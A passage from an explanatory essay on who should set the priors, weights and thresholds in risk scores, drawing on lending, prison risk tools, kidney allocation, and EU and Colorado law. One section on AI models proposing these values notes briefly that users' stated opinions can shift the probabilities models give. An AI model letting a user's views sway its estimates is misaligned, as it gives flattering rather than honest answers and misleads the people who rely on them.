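A different score may also leave a person's decision unchanged. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models, trained on slightly different past data, placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. On average, applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score.

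Those officers also read essays and recommendations, and the university used no cut-off. A lender that automatically refuses everyone above one third has no such buffer. An audit should therefore follow each change through to the final decision, which may mean testing how staff respond to different scores.

Disagreement between models can also be useful. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' predictions depended only on a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, and that comparing models can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. If a lender's models disagree about an applicant, someone has good reason to review the application.

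### How an audit can go wrong

Whoever chooses the ranges has a lot of control over the result. If the lender's auditor leaves out the 20% threshold, only one of the four remaining combinations leads to refusal, and the applicant's case looks much less contested. The auditor also chooses how to measure fairness. Simson and colleagues evaluated each of their models in 28 ways, for example by combining all minority groups into one or by testing only people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the measured gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. Very small groups probably explain part of this variation, since a few people can determine their error rates.

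A manipulated audit may report that no decision changes, without giving reasons for the ranges it tested. Manipulation is harder if the auditor sets the ranges before computing any results. The auditor can also report the value at which the decision changes. With a prior of 10% and a threshold of one third, for example, the lender refuses only if the likelihood ratio is above 4.5. A reader who distrusts the auditor's range can then judge whether the ratio is above 4.5.

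An audit can also miss a choice that every version shares. Greene and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound on inconsistency, because designers can't vary things such as how the authorities recorded the original data. The same warning applies to an outcome that nobody thought to question. The hospital score that predicted cost would have understated Black patients' illness however many accurate versions its developers had compared, and the agreement among those versions would have looked reassuring.

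A wide range can stall a decision. If a loan officer learns only that an applicant's risk is between 14% and 40%, the file may sit in a queue until the applicant no longer needs the money, which amounts to a refusal. The officer may also decide on a hunch that nobody records. The lender can avoid both by deciding in advance what to do when the combinations lead to different decisions.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the good models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single model of the same type, this rule reduced the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. Singh and Castillo defend the rule for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person scored. It would be a bad rule for heart disease, because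 it would deny treatment to some people who need it. The scores also depend on how many models the auditor includes, since adding one can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it.

Finally, outcome data can't check a value judgment. Suppose the lender makes loans to 100 existing customers with a missed payment, and 24 default, as predicted. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, the 24 defaults cancel the earnings from 48 of the 76 repaid loans, so the lender was right to lend. If a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the defaults cancel the earnings from 96 repaid loans, so the lender should have refused. The repayment records are the same in both cases. Accurate predictions therefore don't justify calling the threshold "validated". Trying many thresholds and keeping the most accurate one doesn't validate it either, because accuracy counts a mistaken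 refusal and a default as equally bad.

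## Deciding who sets each number

Repayment records can't show whether a default is twice or four times as bad as refusing a good loan, so somebody has to decide, often whoever configured the software. The decision could instead be made by the organisation that uses the score, an expert panel, a legislature or regulator, the people being scored, an individual patient or juror, or an AI model whose proposals a named person adopts.

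Four questions help in comparing the candidates for setting a number. Does the candidate know the relevant facts? Is it harmed by errors? Can the people affected demand reasons from it and impose consequences? Can it change the number when the number turns out to be wrong? A stake in the result counts both for and against a candidate, because someone harmed by errors has a reason to avoid them and also to shift the harm onto others.

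### Whose values should count

Philosophers who accept Rudner's argument still disagree about whose values should settle how much evidence is enough. Heather Douglas holds scientists responsible, like everyone else, for the foreseeable consequences of their errors. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes her rule that values may help set a standard of evidence but may not serve directly as a reason to accept or reject a claim. Under this rule, a developer may demand strong proof before labelling a disputed loan a default, but may not lower an applicant's estimated risk out of sympathy. The rule doesn't settle whose values the developer should use, so two conscientious developers could follow it and arrive at different numbers.

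S. Andrew Schroeder argued in 2021 that scientists should generally use the values of the public they serve instead of their own. In Philip Kitcher's version, these are the values that representatives of different viewpoints would agree on after an informed discussion. Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt object that we can't expect public debate to lead everyone to rank the same values in the same order. They are probably right, but a public decision doesn't need unanimity. A lender or a consumer group can accept the result of a vote it lost, provided the procedure was fair and it can reopen the question later.

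Stephen John prefers fixed standards for public scientific statements. A scientist addressing a mixed audience can't adjust the standard of evidence to every listener's values, but a known, uniform standard at least lets listeners know what to expect. The 50% prior in paternity testing has this advantage. It also shows the weakness of fixed standards, since jurors who don't know about the convention will take the resulting percentage at face value.

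### The developer and the organisation using the score

Developers know the data best, and they notice choices that nobody else does, such as how to treat a band with four applicants. They usually know less about the setting where a customer will use the score. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* discusses an academic recruitment tool that rates the sentiment of applicants' CVs. The tool labels "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and a plain statement of interest in a software job as neutral. Giving weight to that rating would work against a university that wants modest, careful programmers and against applicants from cultures that discourage self-praise.

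A widely sold score also gives its developer more influence than any single lender has. Suppose five lenders each mistakenly refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay. All five would refuse about one such applicant in 100,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten if they used the same score and threshold. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, but applying elsewhere helps a refused applicant less when every lender buys the same score.

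The organisation using the score knows its own purpose, holds the outcome records, can change a setting at once and bears some of the losses from errors. Its main weakness is that it counts its own losses in full but other people's only as far as the law or its reputation requires. The lender's threshold of one third leaves out the harm a mistaken refusal does to the applicant.

Formal responsibility also has little effect if nobody in the organisation exercises it. The Dutch probation service, whose risk tool ran with faulty software for years, consists of three organisations that work together. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, they had not made any one person or body responsible for using and maintaining their risk tools. Staff who understood the tools were spread across the three organisations, advised case by case, and left the decisions to the three boards. Nobody scheduled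 regular validation, and nobody measured discrimination after the 2020 warning about ethnic profiling.

The First Step Act, by contrast, requires the US Department of Justice to validate its prison tool, PATTERN, every year. In the 2021 review, consultants found serious coding errors about a year after the Bureau of Prisons began using the tool. The Dutch errors lasted from 2018 until inspectors found them in 2025. The Dutch inspectorate has since recommended regular validation, a software check after every change and a progress report every six months.

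### Expert panels

Medical guideline panels show what experts can contribute. They read the trials, publish their reasoning and rarely gain directly from a particular patient's treatment. Drug companies do gain, so in 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that a panel's chair have no conflicts of interest and that members with conflicts be a minority. The societies behind the cholesterol guideline likewise bar people with relevant industry ties from chairing a writing committee.

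Such rules deal with money better than with professional outlook. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts in prevention and primary care, recommended against routine PSA screening for prostate cancer, and the American Urological Association objected. The task force also differs from the cardiology societies on statins. The societies' 2018 guideline recommended statins from a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%, while the task force's firmer recommendation in 2022 started at 10%, using the same risk equations. The two panels reviewed much of the same evidence and chose different thresholds, and neither figure is a mistake.

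Patients might choose yet another threshold. Henock Yebyo, Hélène Aschmann and Milo Puhan published a model in 2019 that weighted the benefits and harms of statins by how much people in a preference survey minded each outcome. For men, the benefits outweighed the harms only above a ten-year risk of 14% to 21%, depending on age. The model counted some harms whose link to statins is disputed, so the true figures may be lower. Even so, the study used people's preferences, which no trial provides and a panel of cardiologists can't supply from expertise alone.

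A panel also has to combine its members' views, and the method can change the result. Suppose three people set the lender's threshold. One thinks a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, another thinks it costs twice as much, and the third thinks the amounts are equal. Their thresholds are 20%, one third and 50%. Averaging the thresholds gives 34%, but averaging the multiples gives 2.33, which corresponds to a threshold of 30%. An applicant with a 31% risk would get the loan if the panel averaged the thresholds, but not if it averaged the multiples.

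Taking the middle view avoids this problem, because it gives one third either way. It also discourages exaggeration. If the most lenient member asks for 90% instead of 50%, the average threshold rises to 48% but the middle one doesn't move. However, the middle view ignores how strongly the others feel, which matters if one of them represents the people who bear most of the harm.

### Legislatures, regulators and public comment

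Only a legislature can legitimately tell every lender to accept a loss for the sake of fairness, because voters can remove its members and its rules bind competitors equally. But few legislators can evaluate a model's coefficients, and amending a statute takes years. Congress therefore told the Justice Department to sort federal prisoners by risk, and let the department define recidivism and set the score range for each risk level.

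A regulator has more expertise and can hear from the people affected, though it need not do what most of them want. Most comments on the 2026 change to Regulation B opposed it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted it anyway. That is not improper in itself, since comments are not votes and organised groups can generate thousands of them. A comment process works if it brings in information or arguments that the agency must answer.

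The Justice Department heard nine statements on PATTERN over two days in September 2022. The National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022) includes one from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which called every design decision "a policy choice laden with values judgments". The ACLU found that a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age on the general tool, so he scores 13 even with the best possible answer to everything else. The minimum band ends at 5, so he cannot reach it however many programmes he completes.

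The practical harm is limited, because prisoners in the low band earn credits at the same rate as those in the minimum band. Still, the finding exposes a choice that the department had not defended. Age may predict rearrest very well, but Congress wanted prisoners to have an incentive to join programmes, and a more accurate weight for age weakens that incentive.

The ACLU and the Justice Action Network, a bipartisan reform group, asked the department to count convictions instead of arrests. In 2020 the department had said that it lacked the data to do so and that other federal agencies used a similar definition. These are reasons of convenience that don't address whether an arrest without a conviction should lengthen someone's time in prison. The criticism may have had some effect, because the department began work on reconviction data a year after the sessions, but it had not changed the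 definition by the 2024 review.

The ACLU also suggested that, once the department had switched to convictions, the credit scheme should admit everyone with a low violent score except those in the general tool's high band. That would admit men from the medium band. By the current measure, 63% of men in that band were arrested again or returned to custody. People who agree on every figure could still reject the proposal. The published list of speakers doesn't identify anyone as a current or former prisoner or as a crime victim.

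### The people scored

People affected by a score can notice effects that developers miss, and they have the most to lose. They also have conflicting interests. Each prisoner would like a lower score, and patients waiting for the same organ compete for it. A good process therefore has to let them argue with one another and give them access to the facts.

The longest well-documented example is the US system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, which transplant professionals, patients and officials spent about ten years revising. The scholar David Robinson published a history of it in 2022. An early proposal would have ranked candidates largely by the extra years of life a transplant would give them, much as the British liver scheme does but without a five-year limit. Older patients stood to lose, and many people objected at public meetings and in written comments. A later proposal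 would have matched most kidneys to recipients of a similar age, but federal officials warned that this could break the law on age discrimination.

The version that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of candidates predicted by a formula to live longest after a transplant, and most of the rest are allocated mainly by waiting time. Waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor referred the patient years later. This helped people whom the health system had been slow to refer, many of them Black.

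The 20% figure settled a dispute between people who wanted the most years of life from each kidney and people who wanted everyone to have a similar chance of getting one. No survival data could have produced it. Experts did the modelling, and their simulations showed everyone who would gain and lose under each proposal.

However, ten years is a long time for a patient on dialysis. The participants were mostly professionals and organised patients, and people whom no doctor had referred for a transplant had little voice. Participation also failed to catch some problems, such as the kidney function equation that made Black patients look healthier than they were, which kept delaying the start of some people's waiting time after the new system began.

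The transplant network could correct some of that because it controlled the waiting list. From January 2023 it required hospitals to look for Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and to restore their lost waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 people had regained an average of about two years. Few organisations that use scores can correct past decisions so directly. The Dutch justice ministry, for instance, can't reconstruct which probation reports would have differed.

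### The individual patient or juror

A patient deciding about a statin bears the consequences of both kinds of error, so there is little worry about shifting harm onto others. The main objection to letting patients set the threshold is practical, and it also applies to biopsies. Many patients have no settled preference and may adopt one from the way the doctor asks. A default threshold that patients have a real chance to change deals with most of this problem.

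A juror's position is different because another person bears the consequences. Jurors hear the rest of the evidence, which is a strong reason for them, rather than the expert, to choose the prior. But jurors usually give no reasons, and they can't revise a verdict when better evidence appears. Juries may also use different priors for two defendants with identical DNA results. Legal systems accept this to keep the state's own expert from deciding how plausible the charge is.

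### An AI model that proposes values

Current AI models can draft a prior, a table of evidence weights and a case for several thresholds within minutes. They can also make the arguments of absent people, such as refused applicants, and run thousands of combinations to find which choices matter. Without this help, a small lender with no statistician might just use the software's default settings.

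However, an AI model loses nothing if it is wrong, and nobody can dismiss or sue it. Naming a person who must adopt each proposal makes someone accountable only if that person really decides. Dutch probation officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said that the tool counted as much as their own estimate and that they had to think less because of it. An executive reviewing fifty plausible AI proposals in one afternoon would probably accept most of them.

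The lender could ask the named person to write down a value and a reason before seeing the AI model's proposal, and could keep both figures. If the person's final choices always match the proposals, the AI model is in effect setting the numbers. The person should also avoid revealing a preferred answer in the prompt, since users' opinions can shift the probabilities models give.

### Disclosing the values afterwards

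Some philosophers and lawyers propose a lighter remedy, letting developers make the judgments if they disclose the values behind them. Disclosure can warn people that a score serves aims they reject and help them recalculate it using their own values. It is useful only if developers are aware of the values behind their judgments and the disclosure reaches the right people in a form they understand.

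Much of this disclosure explains the motive for a choice, which is useful when the choice was deliberate. A company that had announced "we predict cost because insurers want to control spending" would have told hospitals what they most needed to know about the health care score. Disclosing motives is less useful when nobody foresaw the effect. Developers who chose cost because the data were plentiful could have honestly reported that motive without mentioning Black patients, whose lower spending they may not have considered.

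Disclosing value judgments fails when the training procedure finds a pattern that nobody chose. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to appear in photographs with a ruler. The developers had not chosen that pattern, so they had no value judgment about it to disclose. A credit model could also learn to use the format of applicants' bank statements as a proxy for ethnicity.

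Forward-looking disclosure is more useful to the people affected because it describes what the score is likely to do to them. The lender could state that its rule refuses 90 of every 900 applicants who would repay, accepts 40 of every 100 who would default, and counts a default as twice as bad as a lost good loan. An applicant or a journalist could argue with that. But people can only report effects they have thought to look for, so this approach needs testing after launch as well as a statement before it.

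Disclosure helps most when readers can leave, appeal or vote, because it doesn't in itself give them the power to act on what they learn. A bank customer who dislikes a threshold can sometimes try another bank, but a prisoner can't choose a different risk tool.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Stake in the result | Accountability | Power to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data and methods | Sales and reputation | Mainly to customers | High, through updates |
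| Organisation using the score | Its purpose and records | Pays for some errors | To owners, courts and regulators | High |
| Expert panel | Research evidence | Usually small, apart from industry ties | Mainly to its profession | Every few years |
| Legislature or regulator | General, with expert advice | Small | To voters and courts | Slow, but binds everyone |
| People scored | Effects on their lives | Largest | None, unless they hold a formal role | None, unless they hold a formal role |
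| Patient | Own values | Bears both errors | Needs none for a private choice | At any time |
| Juror | All the evidence in the case | None | Almost none | None after the verdict |
| AI model | Broad but uneven | None | None | Only through the person who adopts its proposals |

Who should set a number depends on what kind of number it is. If more data would settle it, knowledge should count most in choosing who sets it, and outsiders mainly need the power to check it. If it determines how harm is divided between people, technical skill gives no one special authority to set it, and the decision should be made by someone the people harmed can hold to account.

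### Who has the better claim to each number

The first decision is which outcome to predict, because it sets the purpose of the score. For a public tool, the legislature or a publicly accountable official has the best claim to make that choice. The developer should explain what the available records measure, and the people scored should have a formal chance to object before anyone estimates a weight. A private lender can reasonably choose to predict missed payments. People still disagree about what to do when the event they care about has no good record. Convictions leave out many crimes and arrests include innocent people, so someone has to choose which distortion is more tolerable.

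Whoever holds the best records should estimate the prior. The organisation can choose the population, because it knows whom it will score, but it should have to show that the people it scores resemble that population. Legislators should decide whether a base rate may differ by sex or race. When records are scarce, the analyst should publish the results for two or more priors, as some courts have wanted paternity experts to do. In a trial, the jurors should set the prior.

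Estimating evidence weights is technical work, so it would make no sense to hold a public vote on the weight of a missed payment. Removing a weight on principle, or keeping one suspected of standing in for ethnicity, is a value judgment. The Dutch equality body's test sensibly puts the burden of proof on the public agency, which has the data needed to show whether the information improves the tool. People will still disagree about how much extra accuracy is enough. A forensic laboratory has the best claim to report how its methods perform on known samples, but a weaker claim to decide which other suspects a juror should consider.

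Who sets the threshold should depend on who is harmed by errors. Patients who bear the harm of both kinds of error should choose their own threshold, starting from a panel's default. When organs or places are scarce, a public process like the one for allocating kidneys is a better way to set it. For early release from prison, an elected legislature should at least state how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and leave officials to convert that ratio into points.

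Lending is the hardest case because the lender risks its own money, but its errors also harm applicants. If a state forced lenders to lend at a loss, some would soon leave the market. A workable division would let the lender set the threshold within legal limits and require it to publish the exchange rate it uses between wrongful refusals and defaults. Informed people disagree on the political question of whether those limits should also take harm to applicants into account.

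An AI model's prompt and conversion table contain every kind of choice. The organisation using the model has the best claim to set both, because only it can test them on its own old files. It should name one person to approve each version and record why "late" means 30 days or why "strong support" means a ratio of 5.7. If a line in the prompt redefines the outcome or brings in a protected characteristic, whoever would decide that question for an ordinary score should decide it here too. It is unsettled how much the maker of a general-purpose AI model should have to tell a lender about changes that alter the model's answers.

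### European law on scores

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. The bureau told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the facts it had used and their weights as a trade secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and the person must have safeguards such as the chance to contest it.

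The ruling doesn't require anyone to justify a threshold. It can make the bureau answerable for an automated refusal based on a cut-off the lender chose. The court did say that a national law authorising such scoring must include safeguards, such as appropriate statistical methods and protection against discrimination. Those safeguards apply more to priors and weights than to the cost of errors.

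In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. The company must explain how it used a fact, but it doesn't have to justify the weight it gave that fact.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring reasons. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many that help authorities assess the risk of reoffending. It bans predicting someone's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Providers of high-risk systems must document the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimises for and how relevant its parameters are. They must also test each system against metrics and probability thresholds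 that they set beforehand.

On a natural reading, this covers the prior, the weights and any threshold that the provider builds in. The provider keeps the documents for the authorities, not for the people scored. Public bodies and lenders that use such a system must assess its effects on fundamental rights, and people can ask them to explain the system's role in a decision. Neither duty clearly requires a lender to justify a threshold it sets itself.

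These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay them, until 2 December 2027 for credit and justice scoring. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists this agreement among the pressures that led Colorado to weaken its own law. There is also disagreement about which systems the duties cover. The Dutch inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system, while the probation service had decided that a formula of this kind was not AI and had made no preparations.

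### Colorado's new rules

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of high-risk systems (Byte Back, 2026), but it never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces it from 1 January 2027 with duties to inform people and review decisions. The new law covers lending, housing, jobs, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, but not criminal justice. It exempts most health care providers from its main duties.

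If a lender's software materially influences a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for the software's name, version and developer and the kinds of data it used, correct false personal data, and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must look at the underlying evidence rather than default to the software's output.

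The law expressly does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant can therefore have a false record of a missed payment removed, but can't use the right to correction to challenge the likelihood ratio of 6 or the threshold of one third. The reviewer must understand the principal factors behind a score, but need not see the model's weights. The law doesn't require a lender to justify a prior, a weight or a threshold.

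One provision on updates would help a careful lender. If a developer changes parameters or default settings in a way that is likely to affect the results materially, it must notify the organisations using its software, though it doesn't have to explain the change. The duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the software for decisions of this kind. A lender that builds its own document reader on a general-purpose AI model may therefore not be notified when a new version misreads fewer files, which raises the right weight for a reported missed payment from 3.1 to 5.0.

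The law does not apply at all to a person who interprets a scorecard in an ordinary spreadsheet that uses no machine learning. The same prior, weights and threshold can therefore be covered or not, depending on the software used.

Colorado's Department of Law has now adopted rules under the law. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they cover decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. The Chamber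 also asked for at least a year to comply.

| Law | In force | Must anyone justify the prior or weights? | Must anyone justify the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law after the SCHUFA ruling | Now | No, but the company must explain how it used the data | No |
| EU AI Act, credit and justice scoring | Agreed date 2 December 2027 | Yes, in the provider's documents for the authorities | Only if the provider builds it in |
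| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | No | No |
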